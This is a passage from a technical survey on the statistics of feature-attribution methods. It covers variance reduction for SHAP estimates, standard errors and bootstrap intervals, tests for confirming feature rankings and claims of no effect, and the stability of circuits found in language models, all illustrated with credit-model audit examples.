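
Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, add a surrogate, a simple approximation of the model whose Shapley values have an exact formula. The program estimates the scores of both the model and the surrogate from the same coalitions. Because it also knows the surrogate's exact score, it can see how far this sample of coalitions has pushed the estimate off, and correct the model's score accordingly:

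$$\tilde\phi_i=\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{model}}-\alpha\left(\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{surrogate}}-\phi_i^{\,\text{surrogate}}\right)$$

Suppose the sampled score for savings status is 0.30. The surrogate's sampled score is 0.27 and its exact score is 0.25, so the sample overstates the surrogate's score by 0.02. With $\alpha=0.9$, the corrected score is $0.30 - 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.282$.

If both sampled scores are unbiased, the corrected score is also unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sampled scores over repeated runs. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so the same precision takes about a fifth of the samples. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, and 0.3 leaves 91%.

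Goldwasser and Hooker's surrogate is a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the model's first and second derivatives at the input. When absent features take their values from the background data regardless of the present ones, its exact Shapley value is

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j-\mu_j)-\tfrac12(x_j-\mu_j)\sum_k h_{jk}(x_k-\mu_k)-\tfrac12\sum_k h_{jk}c_{jk}$$

Here $g_j$ is the first derivative with respect to feature $j$, $h_{jk}$ is the second derivative with respect to features $j$ and $k$, $\mu_j$ is the average of feature $j$, and $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of the two features. For feature 1 in the product model, with input $(2,1)$ and both averages equal to 0.5, the formula gives $1\times1.5-\tfrac12\times1.5\times0.5=1.125$, which is the correct score because the product model is a second-order function.

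The researchers used simulated data and four public datasets. They explained 40 records per dataset and model, repeating each explanation 50 times with 1,000 coalitions. Because a random forest has no useful derivatives, they approximated derivatives by changing each numeric feature by one standard deviation. In some cases the variance fell by as much as 90%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, and rankings became noticeably more consistent.

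The surrogate helps little if the model behaves very differently away from the input, as a model with sharp thresholds might. The program may also estimate $\alpha$ badly from few draws and add noise. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest combining their correction with pairing, but the correction can add almost nothing to what pairing already achieves. A second-order surrogate has interactions only between pairs of features, so if every coalition uses the same background records, pairing makes the surrogate's sampled score exact and the correction is zero.

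### Drawing coalitions by leverage

A data point in a regression has high leverage if its own value strongly affects the fit. With 16 features, plain Kernel SHAP takes about 32% of its draws from the 32 coalitions of one or 15 features, and under 4% from the 12,870 coalitions of eight. Yet each coalition of eight that it draws has about four times the leverage of a coalition of one, so a few draws can have a large effect on the scores.

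*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage. This makes every coalition size equally likely, so with 16 features, each of the 15 sizes gets 6.7% of the draws. The method also pairs coalitions and never draws the same one twice. Its regression reweights the coalitions so that the estimates still converge to the Shapley values, but like Kernel SHAP's estimates, they aren't exactly unbiased.

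Leverage SHAP's theoretical advantage over Kernel SHAP grows with the number of features. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that a number of coalitions proportional to $d\log^2 d$ is enough for Leverage SHAP's error to follow its predictable large-sample pattern, compared with $d\log^4 d$ for Kernel SHAP. These are sufficient numbers with unknown constants, so an auditor can't use them to decide how many coalitions to sample. *Adalina* cites a specially constructed case in which a form of unbiased Kernel SHAP does worse than the leverage version by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or ten with 100 features.

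### Learning a better surrogate

A program can also learn its surrogate from the coalitions it has evaluated. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* fits boosted decision trees that predict a coalition's value from the list of features present. TreeSHAP then gives the exact Shapley values of this surrogate, $g$. Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so

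$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

The program has to estimate only the last term by sampling. If the coalition values vary by about 0.20 and the surrogate's errors vary by only 0.04, the standard error falls to roughly a fifth. Achieving the same reduction without the surrogate would take 25 times as many samples. The result is unbiased if the program fits the surrogate's trees on one set of coalitions and estimates the last term on another.

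Reporting $\phi_i(g)$ without the correction would leave the surrogate's errors in the estimate, however many coalitions the program evaluated. Fumagalli and colleagues tested estimates with and without the correction, using about 100 evaluations per feature. Without it, the mean squared error was about 12 times as high on film reviews and more than nine times as high on crime data.

OddSHAP uses boosted trees only to find the most important interactions, which it then adds to the Kernel SHAP regression. It keeps only interactions among an odd number of features, because the others belong to the even part. The scores still converge to the Shapley values. With 10,000 evaluations, adding about 1,000 interaction terms made the squared error at least six times smaller than with Leverage SHAP, and 62 times smaller on a breast cancer dataset. Adding too many terms made the regression overfit and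 reversed some of the gain.

### Error at equal cost

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on 15 prediction tasks, explaining 30 records for each. The paper's new method chooses coalitions adaptively. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition with an uncertainty. It then evaluates the pair of coalitions expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

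The table gives the typical error of the whole set of scores as a percentage of the scores' overall magnitude (the root of the summed squared errors, divided by the root of the summed squared scores). The German credit data have 20 features here, the crime data 101 and the forest fire data 13.

| Method | German credit, 256 evaluations | German credit, 2,048 | Crime, 256 | Crime, 2,048 | Forest fires, 2,048 |
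|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 15% | 4.6% | 28% | 9.6% | 31% |
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 13% | 3.9% | 45% | 13% | 8.9% |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.7% | 1.7% | 25% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Regression-adjusted | 15% | 2.4% | 36% | 15% | 9.4% |
| OddSHAP | 5.7% | 1.3% | 26% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| ShapleyOG | 4.2% | 1.1% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% |

Across the tasks that allowed up to 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG had the lowest typical error at every budget. It matched OddSHAP, the runner-up, with as few as half the evaluations. Rundel and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP without pairing, so the table understates how accurate it can be. For the same reason, the gap between Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP doesn't isolate the effect of leverage scores.

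If Kernel SHAP's 3.9% error is spread evenly over 20 features, the error is about 0.9% per feature, which is still enough to change the order of features with close scores. An auditor who needs only the ranking can keep sampling until the gaps between scores are clear.

The typical figures also understate large errors, because Rundel and colleagues took the geometric mean of the squared errors, which gives large values less weight than the ordinary mean does. On film reviews with 256 evaluations, ShapleyOG's error is about 14% with the geometric mean and 24% with the ordinary mean.

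Choosing coalitions adaptively takes time as well. For the larger tasks, ShapleyOG's own calculations took about a minute with 2,048 evaluations and 15 minutes with 8,192. It gave the lowest error for a given total time when each evaluation took at least 100 milliseconds. When each took 10 milliseconds, OddSHAP was faster. An evaluation of Patel's random forest with 100 background records takes about 4 milliseconds, so an auditor of such a model would do better with OddSHAP or Leverage SHAP.

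### Small budgets and strong interactions

OddSHAP needs at least ten evaluations per feature to fit its regression. With fewer, it reports the Shapley values of its boosted trees without correction. The effect is visible on the crime data, where the minimum is 1,010 evaluations. With 512, OddSHAP's squared error was about twice that of Leverage SHAP, and with 1,024 it was slightly lower than Leverage SHAP's.

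Regression adjustment also depends on having enough data to learn a good surrogate. On the crime data, it did worse than random orderings at 2,048 evaluations, and at 8,192 its squared error was still about ten times that of Leverage SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well on the same dataset with 11,126 evaluations. The studies used different software for the boosted trees, which may explain much of the difference.

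Strong interactions reduce accuracy most for methods that fit a purely additive regression. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) tested this on synthetic problems with known answers. Kernel SHAP was exact up to rounding on an additive problem, but with many interactions its error stayed near 0.1. Tree surrogates improved more slowly at first but ended up far more accurate. The paper attributes Kernel SHAP's error to its linear assumption, but that assumption can only slow convergence, because a linear regression on all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values.

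Ruling out complex interactions in advance is riskier. Fumagalli and colleagues tested FFD-RD, a fixed design that treats interactions among five or more features as zero. With a tree ensemble on the breast cancer data, its squared error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's. With an image model, its error was about 40 times OddSHAP's, because interactions among many features are strong in neural networks.

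Leverage SHAP beat ShapleyOG at most budgets on the forest fire data, and Rundel and colleagues have no explanation for this. An auditor can't assume that the best method on average is the best for the model at hand. Running two methods on a few records with a much larger budget is a sensible check.

### When exact algorithms make sampling unnecessary

With up to 11 features, SHAP's default budget already covers every coalition, so none of the methods above can improve on the result.

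With more features, an exact algorithm has to use the model's structure. Besides TreeSHAP and the formula for linear models, Fumagalli and colleagues list exact methods for Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

Exact calculation is also possible when a coalition's value is a product of one factor per feature, $v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}u_j$, with $v(\varnothing)=1$. Each leaf of a decision tree gives rise to such a product. The Shapley value is then a single integral:

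$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\big(1-\tau+\tau u_j\big)\,d\tau$$

The variable $\tau$ is the chance that each of the other features is present. With two features and factors of 2 and 3, feature 1 adds 1 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, and the integral gives the average, 2. With 16 features, Gauss–Legendre integration gives the exact answer from eight points, although there are 65,536 coalitions. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) can use fewer points than the exact answer requires, and it picks the number in advance from a bound on the error.

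## Intervals and tests for scores, rankings and claims of no effect

An auditor who can't compute a score exactly needs to know how far off it might be, even when the sampling is efficient. The auditor can usually estimate this from the program's own draws, because a score based on widely varying draws also varies more between runs.

### Standard errors from the draws in one run

When a score is the average of $n$ independent draws, an auditor can apply the square-root rule with the standard deviation of the observed draws, $s$, in place of the unknown true one:

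$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The formula suits expected gradients with a new baseline for each draw, and Shapley values from random orderings.

This takes no extra model evaluations, but it works badly with few draws. With Captum's default of five, a 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors on either side of the score instead of the usual 1.96, because $s$ is itself uncertain. The wider interval doesn't help in the run of the product example where all five baselines happen to have $b_2=1$, because every draw for feature 2 is then zero and so is its estimated standard error.

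Rare, large contributions cause the same problem even with more draws. Suppose a feature changes the output by 1 for one background record in 100 and has no effect for the others. Its true score is 0.01. But 37% of runs with 100 draws contain no such record, so they give a score of zero with a standard error of zero.

The formula also fails when the draws depend on each other. The table compares its result with the true standard error for feature 1 in the product example, using 100 gradients each time.

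| Scheme | Standard error from the formula | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 baselines, one random point each | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10 baselines, ten random points each | 0.061 | 0.175 |
| Each of the four possible baselines 25 times, random points | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Each of the four possible baselines 25 times, stratified points | 0.063 | 0.0013 |

With ten points per baseline, roughly half of the supposed 95% intervals would miss the true score. Averaging the ten points for each baseline fixes this, because the ten averages are independent and the formula can be applied to them. In the last two rows, the program balances its draws across the whole run, so the simplest way to get a standard error is to run it again.

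A standard error measures the spread of estimates around the estimator's own average, so it does not measure bias, such as the integration error from evenly spaced path points.

### Reruns and the bootstrap

The most general way to estimate the standard error of one run's scores is to rerun the whole procedure with different seeds and take the standard deviation of each score across runs. This works however the program draws its samples. The extra runs also make the scores more precise, because averaging $R$ runs makes the standard error $\sqrt{R}$ times smaller.

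A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the standard error. With five runs, the estimate usually lies between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value, and with 20 runs, between 0.69 and 1.31 times. Alice's five runs gave an estimate of roughly 0.03 for credit amount, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.09. Reruns also don't capture noise that the seed doesn't change, such as the noise from SHAP's background sample, which by default is the same 100 records every time.

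The bootstrap imitates reruns without new model evaluations. The program picks $n$ draws at random from the $n$ it already has, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It does this a few hundred times and takes the standard deviation of the results. If the draws come in groups, such as a coalition and its complement, the program must resample whole groups. (Researchers who study circuits in language models resample prompts in the same way.)

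A bootstrap can't recover an effect that is absent from the original sample. If none of the 100 records in the example above shows the rare effect, every resample also gives zero. The bootstrap can also overstate the error. If all 2,048 coalitions of 11 features are evaluated, the scores are exact for the chosen background, but resampling the coalitions would still make them vary.

### Standard errors for Kernel SHAP

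Kernel SHAP gets all its scores from one regression, so there is no separate list of draws for each feature. For their unbiased version, Covert and Lee derived a formula for the errors of all the scores together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\,C\,\Sigma\,C^{\top},\qquad C=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $A$ holds the known probability that each pair of features appears together in a sampled coalition, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. To get $\Sigma$, the program writes each coalition as a list of ones (present) and zeros (absent), multiplies the list by the coalition's value, and computes the covariance of the results. The square roots of the diagonal entries of $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi)$ are the standard errors. The off-diagonal entries are the covariances that an auditor needs to compare two features.

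The formula doesn't apply to the original Kernel SHAP, which most people use. In the product example with 100 sampled coalitions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.075 for the unbiased version, while the original's true standard error is about 0.038.

For the original KernelSHAP estimator, Covert and Lee suggest splitting a run of $n$ coalitions into small independent sub-runs of $m$ coalitions each. The variance between the sub-runs, multiplied by $m/n$, estimates the variance of the full run. Goldwasser and Hooker found in their 2023 work on control variates that this method occasionally gave badly wrong estimates. They had split 1,000 coalitions into 20 groups, which left only 50 for each regression on data with about 20 features.

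Goldwasser and Hooker had more success with the bootstrap and with a method that carries the noise in each coalition's value through the regression. The two gave roughly the same variances in their experiments, which drew ten background records for each coalition. However, the second method counts only the noise from the background records. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that the choice of coalitions adds little because Kernel SHAP has little bias, but scores with little bias can still change a lot from one set of coalitions to the next. The bootstrap is the safer default because the second method would give a standard error of zero if every coalition value were computed exactly, even though scores would still differ between reruns.

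### Credible intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, took a Bayesian approach to the same regressions. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, produce credible intervals. A 95% credible interval contains the score with 95% probability, provided that the statistical model behind it is right. That model is

$$y = \phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

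where $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $y$ is the audited model's output for it, and $\phi$ holds the scores. The weight $\pi(z)$ comes from LIME or Kernel SHAP, and a high weight means that the method expects a small error. With weak prior assumptions, the centre of each interval is essentially the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP score. The width depends on how badly the linear formula fits the outputs and on how many copies the program has tried.

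The audited model is deterministic, so $\varepsilon$ stands for its departures from a straight line. Slack and colleagues tested how well these can be approximated as independent noise. They computed intervals from 100 altered copies and counted how often these contained the score from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals did so 91.4–97.2% of the time across 13 sets of records and images. For BayesSHAP the range was 87.9–98.4%, with both of the tabular datasets below 90%. An auditor who uses BayesSHAP on tables should expect about one interval in ten to miss, rather than one in 20.

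Slack and colleagues also give a formula for how many more copies the program needs after trying $S$:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

Here $s^2$ is the average weighted squared misfit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $W$ is the desired half-width of the score's 95% interval. The paper calls $W$ the width, but entering the full width would give about a quarter of the copies needed. With $s^2=0.04$, $\bar\pi=0.5$, $W=0.02$ and 200 copies so far, the program needs about 2,900 more. No single number of copies suits every input. For images of the digit 4, the requirement ranged from 200 to 5,000 copies at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at tighter ones.

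### Intervals for average importance

Auditors often summarise a feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP score over many records. Sampling noise biases this average upwards, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If a feature's true score is zero for every record but each computed score has a standard error of 0.05, the average absolute score will be about 0.04. Adding records narrows the interval but doesn't move it towards zero, which requires more draws per record.

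For squared scores, the bias can be removed by computing each score twice with independent draws and multiplying the two results. The errors are then independent, so the product is right on average. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, does this for a related measure of importance and attributes poor coverage in the experiments entirely to the uncorrected bias. With the correction, 91–96% of the 95% intervals for each of five features contained the true value. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so even 91% is compatible with a true rate of 95%.

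Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for average absolute and average squared SHAP scores. They want to explain the real relationship between features and outcomes, which they have to estimate from data. Errors in that estimate would bias a simple average, so they add two correction terms:

$$|\phi(X)|^p+\gamma(X)\{\psi(X,X')-\phi(X)\}+\alpha(X')\{Y'-\mu(X')\}$$

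The power $p$ is 1 for absolute scores and 2 for squared ones. $\phi(X)$ is the estimated SHAP score for record $X$, and $\psi(X,X')$ is the score with $X'$ as the only background record. $Y'$ is the actual outcome for $X'$, and $\mu(X')$ is the predicted one. The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ make small errors in $\phi$ and $\mu$ cancel. Suppose the true score is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.11. Squaring the estimate gives 0.0121 instead of 0.0100. For squares, $\gamma$ is twice the estimated score, so the first correction averages $0.22\times(0.10-0.11)=-0.0022$, which brings the result to 0.0099.

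The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where this kind of correction breaks down. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta=50$, a score of 0.1 barely changes, while a score of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.005. They prove that the intervals become accurate in large samples if $\beta$ grows at the right rate. Their experiments measure the accuracy of the estimated SHAP scores but don't test how often the intervals contain the true value.

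The main limitation of these intervals for an audit is that they don't measure what the lender's model relies on. They could show that income helps to predict default among real borrowers even if the model ignores income. An auditor should instead compute the scores from the lender's model, with enough draws per record to make the upward bias negligible.

### Confirming a ranking

Suppose savings status comes first in a list of reasons and loan duration second. To test whether savings status really ranks higher, an auditor can divide the gap between their scores by the standard error of the gap, but the threshold must account for the auditor having chosen which feature to test after seeing the result. If the two features' true scores were equal, one would still come out ahead, and its lead would exceed 1.64 standard errors in 10% of runs. The lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to keep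 the error rate at 5%.

*Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) shows that a clear lead over the runner-up doesn't always establish that the top-scoring feature truly ranks first. Suppose three features have scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10. The leader is 3.5 standard errors of the difference ahead of the runner-up but only 0.8 ahead of the third feature, which could easily be the true leader because its score is so noisy.

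In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025), the leader therefore has to beat every other feature. The p-value against feature $j$ is

$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\big((\hat\phi_1-m)/\tau\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\eta-m)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The value $m$ is an average of the two scores that gives more weight to the more precise one, $\tau=\mathrm{SE}_1^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_j^2}$, and $\eta$ is the larger of $m$ and the highest score among the remaining features. The numerator is the chance of such a high leading score if the two features were tied, and the denominator adjusts for testing the feature that happened to come first. In the example, the p-values are 0.0004 against the runner-up and 0.43 against the noisy feature. The larger one counts, so the auditor can't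 confirm first place.

Goldwasser and Hooker build two procedures from this test. One confirms the order of features by testing the first-ranked feature against all those below it, then the second-ranked against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The other confirms a top-k set, for a $k$ chosen in advance, by testing every feature inside the set against every feature outside it.

With 20 features and $k=5$, the set procedure makes 75 comparisons but needs no multiple-comparison correction. If the set is wrong, some feature outside it truly ranks equal to or above one inside it. The procedure can confirm the wrong set only if that pair passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

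Both procedures assume independent errors, which Kernel SHAP scores don't have. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, proves a rule that also covers correlated scores. For every pair with one feature inside the top-k set and one outside, the auditor divides the gap between their scores by the gap's standard error, which accounts for their covariance. If the smallest ratio exceeds 1.96, the auditor can confirm the set at the 5% level. For 20 independent scores with equal standard errors, Tukey's method for comparing all pairs would require a ratio of about 3.5, which takes more than three times as many draws.

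### Confirmed rankings in practice

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the two procedures on neural networks for five datasets, which covered census income, bank marketing, German credit and, in two cases, breast cancer. They explained 30 records from each dataset 50 times, with sampled orderings and with Kernel SHAP, and treated the most common ranking as correct. In all 60 combinations of dataset, method, procedure and error level, the error rate for the worst of the 30 records stayed within the chosen level. At the 5% level, the highest rate was 4%, or two runs in 50.

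The error rates are low partly because a run that confirms nothing counts as error-free. For more than a quarter of the German Credit records, the procedure couldn't confirm even the leading feature at the 5% level. The median number of confirmed places was one at that level and two at the 20% level. A lender that must give four reasons in order could rarely confirm all four with SHAP's default budget, which these tests used.

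The number of draws needed to separate two features depends on the gap between them:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single draws. With a gap of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.15, the required number is $98^2\times0.045$, or about 433 draws per feature. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples this to about 1,730.

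These are minimum figures. If the true gap is exactly 0.02, 433 draws put the expected result on the threshold, and the test succeeds only half the time. An 80% chance of success requires about 880 draws. Adding 10% more draws, the buffer Goldwasser and Hooker suggest, raises the chance only to about 54%.

*SHAP@k* (2023) avoids the problem of exact ties by accepting a feature whose score is within a small margin of the true top $k$. This is a sensible compromise for many audits, since it rarely matters which of two nearly equal features is included, though Goldwasser and Hooker consider it a weakness.

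### Stopping when the result looks significant

Drawing more samples until a test gives a significant result inflates the error rate, because every extra check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. If an auditor tests two tied features at the 5% level after every 200 draws, up to 2,000, at least one of the ten checks will look significant about 19% of the time.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that keep sampling until they can confirm the top features. One of them, SPRT-SHAP, is named after Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. After each batch of coalitions, it computes how many times more probable the results are with the observed gap than with no gap. It confirms the ranking once this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ for every comparison, where $\alpha$ is the allowed rate of false confirmations and $\beta$ is the allowed rate of missed ones. With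 $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$, the ratio has to reach 16.

StableSHAP uses sampled orderings and starts with 100 draws per feature. When it can't separate two features, it discards their draws, calculates a new number of draws with a version of the sample-size formula, and samples those two again. It therefore uses few draws on clear cases. For one census record, the leading feature needed only its first 100.

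The guarantees are weaker than the paper states. Wald's proof requires a gap fixed in advance, whereas SPRT-SHAP takes the gap from the data it is testing. For two features with equal standard errors, a ratio of 16 means a lead of about 2.6 standard errors. Two tied features would reach that lead in about 5% of audits with 15 evenly spaced checks, and more often with the 50 checks the experiments allowed. StableSHAP's fresh draws make each test independent of the last, but the chance of a false result still grows with each attempt. With three attempts at the 5% level, tied features would pass at least once 14% of the time.

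Exact ties are rare, and measured error rates stayed within the chosen levels of 10% and 20%. StableSHAP's error rates reached both levels, while SPRT-SHAP's never exceeded 8%. These rates cover only records for which an algorithm confirmed the result in at least 90% of runs, so they leave out the hardest cases. SPRT-SHAP often ran out of samples. At the 10% level, it couldn't reliably confirm the order of the top five features on any of the datasets, even with 50,000 samples.

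An auditor can avoid these problems by fixing the number of checks beforehand. With ten evenly spaced checks, requiring a lead of 2.56 standard errors at each one keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Stopping when the scores are precise enough, rather than when a difference is significant, is also much safer because the rule doesn't favour any particular ranking. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If it is 2% of the gap after 500 coalitions, the square-root rule predicts that about 2,000 in total will be enough.

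### Claims of no effect

A score that isn't significantly different from zero is not evidence that a feature has no effect. A very noisy run would miss an effect of almost any size, so if such scores counted as evidence, the least careful audits would be the most likely to clear a model.

To support a claim of no effect, an auditor has to set a tolerance, the size of the largest score that would be too small to matter. The claim is supported only if the whole interval lies between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance. The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the interval, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough to contain it.

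Suppose age has a score of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.010, and the tolerance is 0.01, or one percentage point of predicted default risk. A 90% interval tests the claim of no effect at a 5% error rate, because the true score cannot be both above 0.01 and below −0.01. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the score, from −0.012 to 0.020. The score is far from significant, but the data do not support the claim of no effect, because they are compatible with an effect twice the tolerance.

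If the score stayed at 0.004, the standard error would have to fall to $0.006/1.645$, or 0.0036, which would take about 7.5 times as many draws. A score of 0.008 would take about 68 times as many. If the true score is above 0.01, more draws will only make the failure clearer.

Whitehouse and colleagues point out that when a feature truly has no effect, both the error and the estimated standard error shrink towards zero faster than usual, so the normal approximation behind the interval fails. They therefore set a minimum value for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

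When every draw is zero, an auditor can use a simpler bound. If none of $n$ independent draws changes the output, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about $3/n$ of all possible draws would change it. A probability can change by at most 1, so 300 draws without a change support the claim that the score is within 0.01 of zero. In the rare-record example above, 100 draws without a change are consistent with a score of up to 0.03, a range that includes the true score of 0.01.

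### Intervals for many features

A 95% interval for one feature contains the true score 95% of the time. With 16 features and independent errors, the chance that at least one interval misses its true score is 56%. An auditor who scans the list for surprising scores will tend to pick those that noise has exaggerated.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate among the features. With 16 features, each interval must extend 2.96 standard errors instead of 1.96, and restoring the original width takes about 2.3 times as many draws. The number of draws needed grows slowly as more features are added. For a text of 500 words, each interval must extend 3.89 standard errors, which requires about four times as many draws as a single word would. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) applies this correction to scores that are frequencies, using exact binomial intervals instead of the normal approximation.

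Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary when the errors are strongly correlated. An auditor using the bootstrap can get narrower ones by recording, for each resample, the largest error across all features, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors replaces the Bonferroni multiplier of 2.96. For screening thousands of genes or words, Gnasso mentions a looser alternative that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged features. It suits a search for leads but doesn't support a firm claim about any single feature.

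An auditor who tests 16 features and reports any that look significant needs to correct for multiple testing. An auditor can use the ordinary interval for age if they named age in advance as the only feature of interest. The claim that age, sex and nationality all have negligible scores also needs no correction, because the auditor can make it only if all three features pass their tests.

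## Sampling uncertainty in circuits inside language models

Auditors of language models may want to know which internal parts produce a behaviour, as well as which words in the prompt matter. Researchers usually describe these parts as a circuit, a small set of internal connections. They find the circuit by scoring every connection on a set of prompts, so another set of prompts can give a different circuit.

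### Patching and edge attribution

Most language models consist of layers of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process it at each word. Each part adds its output to a running total that all later parts take as input. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each part to every later one. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 32,491 edges in this graph.

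Activation patching measures how much one edge contributes. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a model should complete with a number of at least 73. A corrupted version with 1901 in place of 1973 removes that constraint. The program runs the corrupted prompt and stores the signal on every edge. It then runs the clean prompt with the signal on one edge replaced by the stored one, and records how much the output changes:

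$$S_e(x,x') = M\big(x;\ a_e \leftarrow a_e(x')\big) - M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the corrupted prompt, and $a_e$ is the signal on edge $e$. The output measure $M$ could be the probability of a valid year minus the probability of an invalid one. The corrupted prompt has the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients.

For a given pair of prompts this score is exact, but it takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the scores at once, using two forward runs and one backward pass to compute gradients:

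$$\mathrm{EAP}_e = \big[a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big]\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}\bigg|_{x}$$

The approximation fails when the output levels off. Suppose raising a signal from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and raising it further has no effect. If the signal is 2 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over evenly spaced points between the two prompts. Half of those points have a gradient of 1, so the score is $-2\times\tfrac12=-1$, which is correct.

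*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that EAP-IG can still rank edges wrongly because a signal may not change evenly between the two prompts. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean one. Suppose one signal equals $\alpha^2$ and adds its square to the output, while another equals $\alpha$ and adds 0.9 times its value. Patching the first changes the output by 1 and patching the second changes it by 0.9, but EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.9, which reverses their order. The paper's method, CEAP, moves between the prompts in steps and multiplies each gradient by the signal's actual change over that step, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.9 when the steps are small.

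### From edge scores to a circuit

To describe a behaviour across many prompts, the program averages each edge's score over a prompt set. It keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value and removes any that lead nowhere. The estimand for each edge is its average score over all prompts of that kind.

A tiny change in scores can move an edge across the cut-off and so change the circuit. Suppose a circuit keeps the ten highest-scoring edges, and the tenth and eleventh have true average scores of 0.105 and 0.100. If each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are independent, the two edges will appear in the wrong order in 36% of samples of 100 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to 13%.

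If two circuits have $n$ edges each and share $m$ of them, their Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{m}{2n-m}$$

Replacing one edge with another lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.90 for a 20-edge circuit, 0.75 for a seven-edge circuit, and 0 for a one-edge circuit.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change on three standard tasks: greater-than (the task with the years), indirect object identification (IOI) and subject–verb agreement (SVA). In IOI, the model should complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In SVA, it should choose a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

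One study tested GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. It made 100 bootstrap datasets of prompts and reran the whole EAP-IG circuit search on each. It also tried fresh datasets from the same kind of source, and paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.561 with the bootstrap, 0.790 with fresh datasets and 0.799 with paraphrasing.

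| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
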